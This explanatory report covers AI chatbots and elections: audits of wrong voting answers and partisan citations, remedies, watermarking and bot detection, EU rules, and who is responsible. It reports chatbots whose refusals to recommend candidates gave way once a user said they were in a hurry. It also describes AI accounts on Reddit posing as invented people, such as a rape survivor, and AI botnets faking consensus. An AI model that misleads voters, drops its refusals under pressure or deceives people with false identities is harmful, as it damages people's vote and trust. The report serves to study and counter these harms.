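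In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early.

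Spanish speakers again got less help. For the same voting questions, 32% of Spanish prompts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of English ones. A developer that trains a model to abstain should therefore check whether it abstains equally often in every language.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done some of its research through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's answers there similar to those on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections, while Meta pointed to its general spending on safety. SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not respond.

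OpenAI said "the experiment described" was unrepresentative because it set out to elicit a particular response. That criticism applies much more to a separate test, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, than to IFPG's study, which used questions copied from Google's autocomplete. Anthropic also said that only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one September week asked for voting recommendations, but a wrong deadline harms people who never ask for recommendations. IFPG's study was limited to close races, and the group promised its full methodology only with a later report.

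### Partisan sites that look like local news

In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of how often chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as local news outlets. Its analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had covered. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and 7.7% cited only these sites in the text. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

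Each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 of them, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in ten, Meta AI in nine and Grok in seven. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but with so few answers, the difference between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be due to chance.

NewsGuard built its questions around topics the sites had written about, so the 48.2% is far above what an ordinary voter would encounter. In IFPG's much larger collection, partisan outlets of all kinds made up 8.3% of citations even on questions that repeated attacks on candidates. NewsGuard also counted citations, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source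 ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The near-total lack of disclosure is still the audit's most useful finding, because anyone can check it by reading the answers.

### Answers about the news

European public broadcasters have run one of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers about news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The most common weakness was sourcing, which was seriously flawed in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

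The broadcasters found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, and the assistants have changed a great deal since October 2025. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, which gives them a reason to grade the answers strictly, but they know their own reporting better than any outside grader.

Error rates from different tests can't be compared directly. In January and February 2026, States United found no factual errors in 402 answers to routine election questions about three states, compared with an error rate of 7–8% the previous autumn. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of election answers in a study by Forum AI contained an error. States United checked simple facts such as dates, and even answers without errors could be incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT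 left out candidates 88.9% of the time. A developer should therefore test its chatbot on the questions its own users ask, and score completeness as well as accuracy.

### Answering from vetted sources

A builder can prevent many false answers by controlling which sources the chatbot uses. For Grace's question, the builder can require the chatbot to use her state's election website and to tell her if the date is not there.

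Experiments with specialised voter guides are encouraging. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that people who used BallotBot, a chatbot for questions about ballot measures, answered in-depth questions 18% more accurately and 10% faster than people who used the traditional printed-style guide. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* studied 2,474 voters in California and Texas to test a guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election reference site. Users rated the guide as accurate and unbiased. These ratings are weaker evidence than the BallotBot users' test scores, because participants in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

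A partnership with a good source does not guarantee accurate answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both work with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, but the Post still found significant errors in their voter guides. ChatGPT and Claude often add a link to a trusted partner below an answer, but the link does not correct errors in the answer itself.

Without a fixed list of sources, a chatbot's choice of sources can also change quickly. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes another Post test, in which Copilot cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT cited it in 22%. One man runs the site, largely with AI tools. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. The site's founder says it draws on official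 sources. If so, a chatbot could use those sources directly and avoid any errors the site introduces.

### Checking claims against their citations

The next step is to check whether the sources support the answer. Software can split a draft into separate claims, fetch the passage cited for each one, and use a second model to test whether the passage supports the claim. The chatbot then removes or rewrites any claim that fails.

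Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims have no support in their sources. A checker that catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest will remove 80 unsupported claims and 45 supported ones. Of the 875 claims that remain, 20 are unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 10% to about 2.3%. Checking also loses some information, slows the answer and adds the cost of running a second model.

Google says its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, but AI Mode got Hoyer's race wrong. Checking citations also cannot catch an error in the source, as when ChatGPT's wrong answer about Burke County matched myvotega.com. Citation checks are therefore much more useful when the developer has already chosen good sources.

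### Disclosing who runs a source

If a chatbot cites a partisan site, it can tell the user who runs the site. For example, Novaknown cites local reporting that American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, while One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs The Alaska Navigator. A label such as "published by a Republican-aligned group" would let readers judge the article for themselves.

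A chatbot can tell users who owns a site only if its developer knows. NPR could not find out who operates the Kalamazoo Beacon or the nine similar sites promoting other candidates. In such cases the chatbot can still say that the owner is unknown and that every story is about the same candidate. It can also rank such sites lower. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting them while ChatGPT cited them, so developers can already do this to some extent.

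### Redirecting voters to officials

For some questions, the safest answer is to refer the user to an official source. A chatbot rarely has the precinct maps to match a voter's address to a polling station, so it should send the voter to the official lookup tool. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. Developers could make chatbots refer users to official sites for questions about deadlines and postal voting too.

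The chatbot can answer Grace as well as refer her, by giving the date, saying where it comes from and linking to the page where she can register. The link should come first, because chatbots in the Post's test often put their warnings below hundreds of words of partly wrong information. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that such disclaimers have limited effect anyway.

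In February 2026, Google began replacing many AI summaries about elections with plain lists of links. This removed the risk of a false summary, but it also removed useful guidance. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned an official state site. Afterwards, the text never mentioned one, and users had to decide which of about ten links to trust.

Chatbots also have to keep refusing when users persist. In NPR's test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After NPR added that the user was "in a hurry", four gave lists to a liberal and a conservative persona, though none recommended anyone to an independent. IFPG's researchers call these "leaky refusals". They may be worse than answering openly, because a user who has just been told that the chatbot does not give such advice may take the list for neutral information.

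### Correcting known errors

Some errors will get through, and the developer then has to correct more than the reported answer. The owner of myvotega.com corrected the information for Burke County after the Post contacted him, but the site may also have errors for Georgia's 158 other counties. After a report like this, the developer can check the site's other pages, stop using the site if it finds more errors, and add the question to a permanent set of tests. The set should include other counties, wordings and languages.

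One successful retest is weak evidence that a fault is fixed, because chatbots can give different answers on different days. Full Fact repeats its questions daily for this reason. If the developer cannot fix a fault quickly, it can switch off the feature, as Amazon did when it paused Alexa's voter guides. A slow response leaves more people with the wrong answer and may count against the company in a lawsuit over false statements.

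### Who chooses the sources

All these remedies give someone power over what users read. Choosing who should have that power is fairly easy for registration deadlines. States United argues for state election websites because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. The choice is harder for most political questions, which have no such office.

A short list of approved sources would exclude imitation local papers such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, but also a resident's blog reporting that the county has closed a polling station without notice. New local papers, like the imitations, have few articles and little reputation. Names can be similar too. Alaska has both the Juneau Independent, which investigated the partisan sites, and the Alaska Independent, an unrelated partisan site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that some chatbots have already confused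 long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them.

A developer could leave the choice to a rating company such as NewsGuard, which has more experience in judging news sites. But if several developers bought the same ratings, one company's mistakes would affect most chatbot users. Even a fair rule can affect one political side more than the other. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited the left-leaning sites about three times as often as the right-leaning ones, probably because the left-leaning sites published far more. Excluding all 12 would therefore remove many more left-leaning citations, but keeping some of them for balance would leave in sites that deceive readers.

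Axios expects chatbots to become more partisan to please their customers, as left and right in the United States increasingly disagree about basic facts. That would be bad for voters, who need to be told the same voting deadlines whatever their politics. Developers can reduce the pressure by using a strict list of approved sources only for matters such as voting procedure, where an official body is responsible for the information. For contested questions, they can search widely and exclude sites for conduct such as hiding their owners or inventing stories, but never for their opinions. Publishing the exclusions with reasons, and letting publishers appeal, would give wrongly excluded critics a way to be reinstated. Publishing the reasons would also help propagandists evade the rules, so a developer may have to keep some of its detection methods secret.

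## Safeguards for search, social media and published content

Careful sourcing protects people who ask a chatbot questions, but AI output also reaches others through search results, news articles and social media posts. For example, on election morning someone could use AI to make a picture of a flooded polling station and post it with the caption "Closed all day".

This is harder to correct than a wrong answer in a private chat. If a search engine repeats the claim in a summary above its results, everyone who looks up the polling station sees the same error. A correction at noon does not help people who searched at eight and stayed at home. The picture also loses its context when people share a screenshot without the original post, which may have described it as a drill for emergency planners. One person can use hundreds of automated accounts to pose as local residents who saw the water,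 making a single source look like many witnesses.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The simplest safeguard is a notice that a machine runs an account or chat window. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026. Whoever puts an AI system on the market under their own name must design it so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty can apply to a model developer that runs its own chatbot or to an application builder.

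The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are not binding, but regulators will probably follow them. The notice that people are dealing with an AI system has to appear by the start of the conversation, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. Bots on social networks count as AI systems that interact with people. A company must still give the notice when an employee could step in, but not for replies that an employee has properly reviewed and sent.

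Agents have to disclose more. An agent that emails the county to ask whether the polling station is open, for example, should identify itself as AI and name the person it acts for. If its developer cannot predict when the agent will deal with people, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

A notice does little to weaken an argument, but it can stop readers from mistaking 300 bot commenters for 300 neighbours. However, someone who wants to deceive people will leave the notice out.

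### Visible labels, provenance data and watermarks

The second safeguard is to mark the content itself, so that information about its origin can travel with it. One kind of mark is a visible label, such as a word or icon. Another is provenance data, a record of the file's origin stored inside it. The main standard for provenance data, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), protects this record with a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A third kind is a watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, which is a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that software can detect but people normally cannot.

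| | Who can notice it | How it gets lost | How someone can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Anyone who looks | Cropping, or copying the content without the label | Putting an "AI-generated" label on a real photo |
| Provenance data | Software that reads the file | Screenshots, or platforms that strip data from uploads | Stealing a signing key, or photographing a fake with a camera that signs its pictures |
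| Watermark | Software that knows the pattern | Heavy editing, compression or rewriting | Copying the pattern onto real content |

Combining the methods helps because they fail in different ways. A screenshot of the flooded polling station loses the provenance data but may keep the watermark. Suppose that 60% of copies lose their provenance data and 20% lose their watermark. If the losses were independent, 12% would lose both. The real figure would be higher, because someone who deliberately removes one will usually try to remove the other.

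A developer can also compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from each output its system produces, store it, and compare suspicious content with the stored fingerprints. This works even after someone has removed the file's metadata. But the developer then holds a record of what its users made, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data about them.

None of these methods can show that unmarked content is genuine. An unmarked picture may come from an AI tool that adds no marks, or from ordinary photo-editing software.

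### A test for watermarked text

Text has no pixels, so a developer has to hide the pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model usually has several plausible candidates for the next word. Before each choice, software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into marked and unmarked words, and makes the marked ones slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the division and count the marked words. (Real systems work with pieces of words, which makes no difference to the principle.)

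The test compares that count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words in the text, g is the number of marked words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is marked each time. A text without a watermark should contain about γT marked words. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far g typically differs from γT by chance.

In a 200-word text with γ = 0.5, about 100 words would be marked by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 130 words are marked, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts of this length would contain 130 or more marked words by chance.

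Short texts are much harder to test, and most social media comments are 40 words or shorter. If a 40-word post has the same share of marked words, it contains 26 of them and z is only 1.9. About one unmarked post in 25 would score at least as high, so this score is weak evidence that a post is marked.

Rewriting also weakens the test. If someone replaces half of the 200-word text and the new half contains marked words only by chance, the expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1. In practice the test weakens further, because each new word also changes which words count as marked in the next position. Translation removes nearly all of the pattern.

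The cutoff matters because most texts that people check may have no watermark. Among a million 200-word texts without a watermark, a cutoff of 130 marked words would wrongly flag about 13. A cutoff of 115, low enough to catch many of the rewritten texts, would wrongly flag about 20,000. A school that lowered the cutoff to catch more cheats would accuse many honest students.

Some answers cannot carry a watermark because their wording is fixed. A model that gives a voter registration deadline has to write the correct date, whether or not the watermark favours those words. The method therefore works best on long text that can be worded in many ways and worst on short factual statements, including most of the voting information that chatbots get wrong.

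### A mark shows origin, not truth

Abbas and colleagues point out that tools such as C2PA verify which device or program produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Even when these tools work perfectly, they don't establish whether the content is accurate or current. An AI-drawn map to the right polling station would be marked as AI-generated despite being accurate. A real photograph of that station flooded in 2019 could have flawless provenance data and still mislead voters if it were shared on election morning.

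Labels should state how the content was made, for example "image made with AI", without implying that it is false. Otherwise readers may reject accurate material that has a label and trust anything without one. A politician could also dismiss a damaging but genuine recording as fake by pointing out that it lacks provenance data.

Provenance data can also expose people. Someone who films police violence may not want the file to reveal a device, a time or a name. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, criticised a draft of the EU's code of practice on marking for acknowledging privacy for other marking methods but not for signed data. It argued that companies disagree about which signed data count as personal, so they would treat them differently. The Commission's guidelines rightly state that a mark should record how content was made and not who made it.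 A developer can follow this principle by recording the name of the tool and leaving out the user's account.

### Finding accounts that work together

The third safeguard is to look at how accounts behave as a group. This is needed because watermarks are not much use against someone who runs 500 accounts. Short comments cannot carry a detectable watermark, and the operator can choose a model that does not add one.

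Spam filters used to catch many fake accounts because the accounts all posted the same sentences, but a language model can word every comment differently. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. Their search relied on chatbot refusals that some accounts had posted by mistake, with phrases such as "as an AI language model", so it would have missed an operator who deleted those messages.

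OpenAI has also found such campaigns by looking at how people use its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and then replies to them, so that the posts seemed to have started a discussion. Most of the campaigns in that report reached few real people, although OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches.

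Other evidence suggests that AI accounts can persuade people once they have an audience. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments, some in invented roles such as that of a rape survivor. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. The comparison is rough, because the AI and the other users did not answer the same posts. The researchers gave up plans to publish after users protested that nobody had asked for their consent.

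The Reddit accounts each argued alone, so the experiment did not test whether a fake crowd is more convincing than a single fake person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents with memories and lasting identities could work together to create a false consensus. This is technically plausible, but good measurements of the effect on voters are scarce.

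A platform can detect coordination by counting coincidences, such as two accounts posting the same link within a minute of each other. Suppose that two unrelated accounts do this 0.3 times a month on average. The chance that they do it at least five times in a month is about 1 in 63,000. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a threshold of five would wrongly flag nearly 8 million unrelated pairs a month. With a threshold of ten, the platform should expect to wrongly flag fewer than one.

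Real people are less independent than this calculation assumes. Members of a trade union may all share its statement within minutes of getting an email, and supporters of one party follow the same news. Platforms therefore need further evidence, such as accounts that share a device or were all created on the same afternoon. Even then, asking the owners to verify themselves is a better first step than deleting the accounts, because verification takes a genuine user a few minutes but the operator of 500 accounts much longer. Platforms should not require users to display their real names, since some have good reasons to post anonymously.

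Model developers and platforms each have only part of the evidence of a coordinated campaign. The developer may notice one customer asking for 500 different comments about the same flood, while the platform can compare the accounts that post them. They can find more campaigns by sharing this information, but they should share only what an investigation needs. If the campaign's operator runs a downloaded model, the developer can't see the requests, so the platform has to detect the campaign without the developer's help.

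### What developers must mark under Article 50

Article 50 also makes much of the marking described above a legal duty. Companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video in the EU must mark the output in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the mark so that others can check for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with these requirements.

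The duty applies to finished systems, not to models on their own. A developer that only supplies a model to other companies does not have to mark the model's output, though the Commission encourages it to. An application builder can use the model developer's watermark, but must still show that it meets the law's requirements. The duty also applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

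Source code, very short outputs and messages between machines need no mark. Standard editing is also exempt, so a tool may correct grammar or remove noise from a recording without marking the result. Summaries and rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning do need a mark.

That line is hard to draw for tools that polish people's posts, such as the one LinkedIn offered for more than two years before withdrawing it. These tools can shift the opinion in a post, so a company cannot assume that its own counts as a mere editor. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that existing EU law is enough for AI that shapes opinion between people at scale. A mark would show that AI had edited a post, but not that the AI had pulled thousands of posts in the same direction.

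### What deployers must disclose

An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must label it with a disclosure people can see or hear, and cannot rely on the developer's hidden mark. The law's definition covers realistic images, audio and video of people, objects, places or events that would falsely appear authentic. According to the guidelines, the subject need not exist as long as it plausibly could, so an invented polling station would count. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical need only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil them.

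However, the duty does not apply to people who act privately, and the guidelines exempt them even if they spread their deepfakes on social media. A campaign must label the picture of the flooded polling station if an employee posts it as part of the job, but Article 50 does not require anyone to label it if a neighbour posts it privately. The picture must still carry a hidden mark from the image generator, but a platform that only passes it on is not a deployer. The guidelines only "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and help users detect such content.

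Exempting private citizens leaves a serious gap, because a neighbour's picture can mislead voters as easily as a campaign's. But a duty on every citizen would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. Preserving developers' marks would be a much smaller burden for platforms, and if they don't do it, the developers' work may be wasted.

### The exception for human editors

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it does not count as published.

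The publisher does not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The publisher loses the exception if it uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Under the guidelines, publishers should also make the responsible person or office easy to find.

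The exception is sensible because newspaper readers depend mainly on whether a competent person checked the article. It also gives publishers a reason to keep human editors. But readers and regulators cannot tell from an unlabelled article whether an editor spent an hour or ten seconds on it. A publisher that relies on the exception should therefore record who reviewed each text, when, and what they changed.

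Partisan publishers can use the exception. An imitation local newspaper in the EU could publish AI-written stories without a label if a party activist checked them first. It would have to name whoever is responsible for the content, which might help readers more than a label would.

### The code of practice

Article 50 does not specify a marking technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. One part is for companies that generate content and another is for deployers, who can use an optional EU icon as their label.

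The code generally requires more than one layer of marking because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, no single technique currently meets the legal standard. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, lists the layers as signed provenance data, an invisible watermark and optional fingerprinting or logging. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of the signed data. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code recommends adding further data to the file only if they contain no personal or commercial information.

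According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the code by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* also lists OpenAI. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to prove it another way and may get more questions from regulators. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

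The number of signatures shows that large developers accept the approach. To find out how well their marks survive, testers would have to take marked files from each company, post them on the main platforms, download or screenshot them, and count the marks that remain. They should do the same with real photographs to measure false alarms.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on services that spread content. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in this group. Its search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

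The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the start of OpenAI's duties at four months after notification, in January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, also gives OpenAI four months, but a summary of that article gives the end of November.

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service each year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children, well-being and public security. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the assessment should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. It would then cover the partisan sites that pose as local news. They also expect the assessment to cover advertising and the effect on publishers, who may lose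 readers to ChatGPT’s answers.

The company must then reduce the risks it finds through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. For voting questions, it could put the official election website first and test whether fewer people get a wrong date. For realistic fakes made with any tool, the DSA mentions prominent markings. This partly closes the gap the AI Act leaves, because a very large social network may have to deal with the neighbour's picture even though the neighbour does not have to label it. Smaller platforms do not have this duty.

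Independent auditors check OpenAI's compliance every year. The company pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so access for outside researchers is an important second check. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures work. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

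Other researchers have a right to data that are publicly accessible on the service. On a social network, those data include millions of posts, but most of ChatGPT's answers appear only in private conversations. Public data will therefore reveal much less about ChatGPT than about Reddit, so vetted access will matter more for ChatGPT. Researchers could study totals by topic and answers to test questions before asking for anybody's real conversations.

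### Whether chat without search is covered

Many people use ChatGPT without its web search. Suppose a voter asks where to vote and ChatGPT searches for the answer, then answers a second question about identification without searching. The first answer clearly falls under the designation, but the second may not.

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that its decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. If the Commission followed that precedent, ordinary chat could stay outside the designation. But the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and the chat function may be one.

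The wider reading seems better, at least for questions that people would otherwise type into a search engine. The same model writes answers with a search and from memory, and a voter may get this year's rule or an old one depending on whether the software runs a search. An assessment that ignored answers from memory would leave out some of the most likely mistakes. The case is weaker for conversations about a divorce or an illness, which resemble private messages more than published content. The Commission will have to settle the boundary as it supervises the service, and a court may eventually review its decision.

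### From judging statements to regulating systems

The DSA is part of a worldwide change. In the collection that Abbas and colleagues assembled, newer measures cover platforms much more often and individuals less often:

| Share of measures that cover | Before 2016 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 38% | 69% |
| People who create the content | 89% | 65% |
| People who knowingly spread it | 64% | 35% |

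Countries have mostly added the new approach to the old one rather than replacing it. Across the period, 59% of the measures allow imprisonment, and 25% let an official body decide whether a statement is true. Only about 4% of binding laws deal with provenance or labelling, and countries adopted almost all of these after 2023.

The free-speech objection is strongest against laws that let officials judge the truth. For example, Indian rules that a court struck down in 2024 would have let an official unit identify false information about the government itself. Seventy per cent of the measures with such powers expressly allow an appeal or judicial review, but a ruling that restores a post three weeks after an election does little to help its author. Less free countries also tend to grant stronger powers, although the link is modest.

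Rules for systems avoid some of this danger because a regulator can require a notice on bots, a working watermark detector or access for researchers without deciding whether any particular post is true. Abbas and colleagues found no platform governance law that a court had struck down by the end of 2025. That is weak evidence that such laws protect free speech, because many are new and few courts have examined them.

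These rules can still suppress lawful speech indirectly. If a platform risks a large fine for leaving a harmful post up but nothing for deleting a lawful one, it will delete too much. "Negative effects on civic discourse", one of the risks the DSA names, is also vague enough to cover a rude but legitimate protest. Australia abandoned a misinformation bill in 2024 because of political opposition, which arose partly from concerns about free expression, even though the bill dealt mainly with platforms.

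Regulators can reduce the danger by requiring companies to report wrongful removals as well as missed harms, and by letting users appeal to someone independent of both the company and the government. They can also concentrate on conduct, such as running 500 accounts under false identities, which is deceptive whatever the accounts say. Who supervises the rules matters a great deal, because censors can use the same tools. A 2025 Iranian bill combined fact-checking duties, warning labels and removal by platforms with criminal penalties for people who knowingly spread false content. The government withdrew it that July.

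## Who is responsible, from training data to user

Laws that regulate systems still have to assign each duty to somebody. Several organisations usually contribute to an AI system's mistake, and each can blame another.

Suppose a newspaper publisher in the EU offers an election chatbot that a contractor built on one company's language model and another company's search index. A reader named Lena asks for the last day to request a postal ballot. The chatbot gives her the deadline from the previous election, and as a result she cannot vote by post. The four companies involved can all give explanations that are true. The search company says that it indexes millions of pages and never promised that they were current. The model developer says that its model repeated the page correctly. The contractor says that the publisher approved the product, and the publisher says that it relied on experts.

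### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. One solution is to blame whoever is in charge, but that person may have had little control over the decision. Another is to blame the whole group, but then the worst contributor is blamed no more than the least important one. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, holding each responsible if their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

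Sharing responsibility among several parties can also make a harm more likely, because each may rely on the others to check. Suppose the developer, the contractor and the publisher test independently, and each catches 90% of errors when testing carefully. One error in 1,000 then gets past all three. But if each relies on the others and catches only 30%, about 34% of errors get through (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

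### The responsibility gap

We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for it because they can control it and predict what it will do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that perhaps nobody can do either if the machine's behaviour comes from learning. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can be held responsible in the traditional sense.

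One reply is that developers can often predict how frequently a system will fail, even if they cannot predict a particular failure. In the test before the American midterms, Claude's answers on voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three. A developer that has seen such a figure knows that many voters will get wrong answers, though not which ones. Drug companies are not excused for side effects just because they cannot predict which patients will have them.

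The law also makes people pay for harms they could not predict. Employers are liable for many of their employees' mistakes, and owners of dangerous animals for what the animals do. These rules provide compensation even when nobody can be blamed, but some victims want a person to admit having done wrong. There may also be failures that no reasonable test would have found. For the four harms here, though, the gap in responsibility is fairly small, because systematic effects recur, so testing can usually detect them.

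### Causing a harm and being able to prevent it

Lawyers usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without a party's conduct. By this test, almost everyone involved in Lena's case helped cause the harm. She would have got the right date if the search company had updated its copy of the page, if the contractor had limited the chatbot to the election office's website, or if the publisher had tried the question itself.

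The test can also imply that nobody caused the harm. Suppose the model had memorised the old deadline and would have kept to it even after reading a newer page. Neither updating the index nor correcting the model would have prevented the error on its own, so by this test neither company caused it. One repair is to ask whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Both faults pass that test, but so does the election office's old page, which was accurate when the office published it. Causing a harm is therefore not enough for responsibility, and we also need to know what each party ought to have done.

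The ability to prevent the harm is a better guide to who is responsible. The contractor could have restricted the sources in an afternoon, whereas the model developer would have had to make its model better at noticing outdated pages everywhere. The company closest to the user is not always the one best able to prevent harm. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk.

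If responsibility depends on the ability to act, a company can avoid it by making itself unable to act, for example by never monitoring how customers use its model. We should therefore also count the abilities it has given up. But a developer that must prevent every harm will want to monitor every user, and some harms are not bad enough to justify that.

### Knowing about a harm and profiting from it

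A company is more at fault for failing to act on a problem it knows about. If Lena's neighbour reported the wrong deadline on Monday and the publisher left it up until Friday, the publisher has much less excuse for the errors on Thursday. But a rule that considered only what companies actually knew would reward them for not testing, so in most legal systems it also matters what a company should have known.

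The relevant knowledge is often spread across the value chain. The model developer knows how often its model misreads web pages, and the publisher knows that a deadline has changed. Brown recommends that regulators require information to flow down the chain and reports of problems to flow back up to the supplier who can fix them.

The argument from profit is that a company that earns money from a service should not leave the costs to the people it harms. This argument is most useful when nobody was careless. Suppose a publisher's chatbot causes €20,000 of damage a year and a €5,000 check would prevent it. The publisher will buy the check if it has to pay for the damage, but otherwise may not. Profit is a good reason to make somebody pay for harm, but a poor guide to who should prevent it. A county election office earns nothing from its chatbot and can mislead more voters than a newspaper.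 The model developer may earn only a few euros from the same chatbot and still be the only one able to correct a fault in the model.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) distinguish three degrees of company involvement in a harm: causing it, contributing to it, and being linked to it only through products or business partners. The principles are not binding, but many companies have adopted them. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop its part and help to put things right. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the others involved, but the principles do not require it to provide a remedy itself.

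Suppose the publisher stores Lena's political views without asking her. The publisher causes the harm. The contractor contributes to it if it delivered the chatbot with storage switched on and no way to turn it off. If the model developer's terms forbid storing users' political views without asking, and the developer had no reason to suspect the publisher was doing so, it may only be linked to the harm.

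The boundary between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is vague, and companies have a reason to claim they are only linked. The UN's human rights office has said that a company can move from one category to the other over time. If the developer learns that dozens of customers are storing voters' views and does nothing, it starts to contribute. This seems right, because by then the developer could end the practice and has chosen not to.

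### EU duties for model developers

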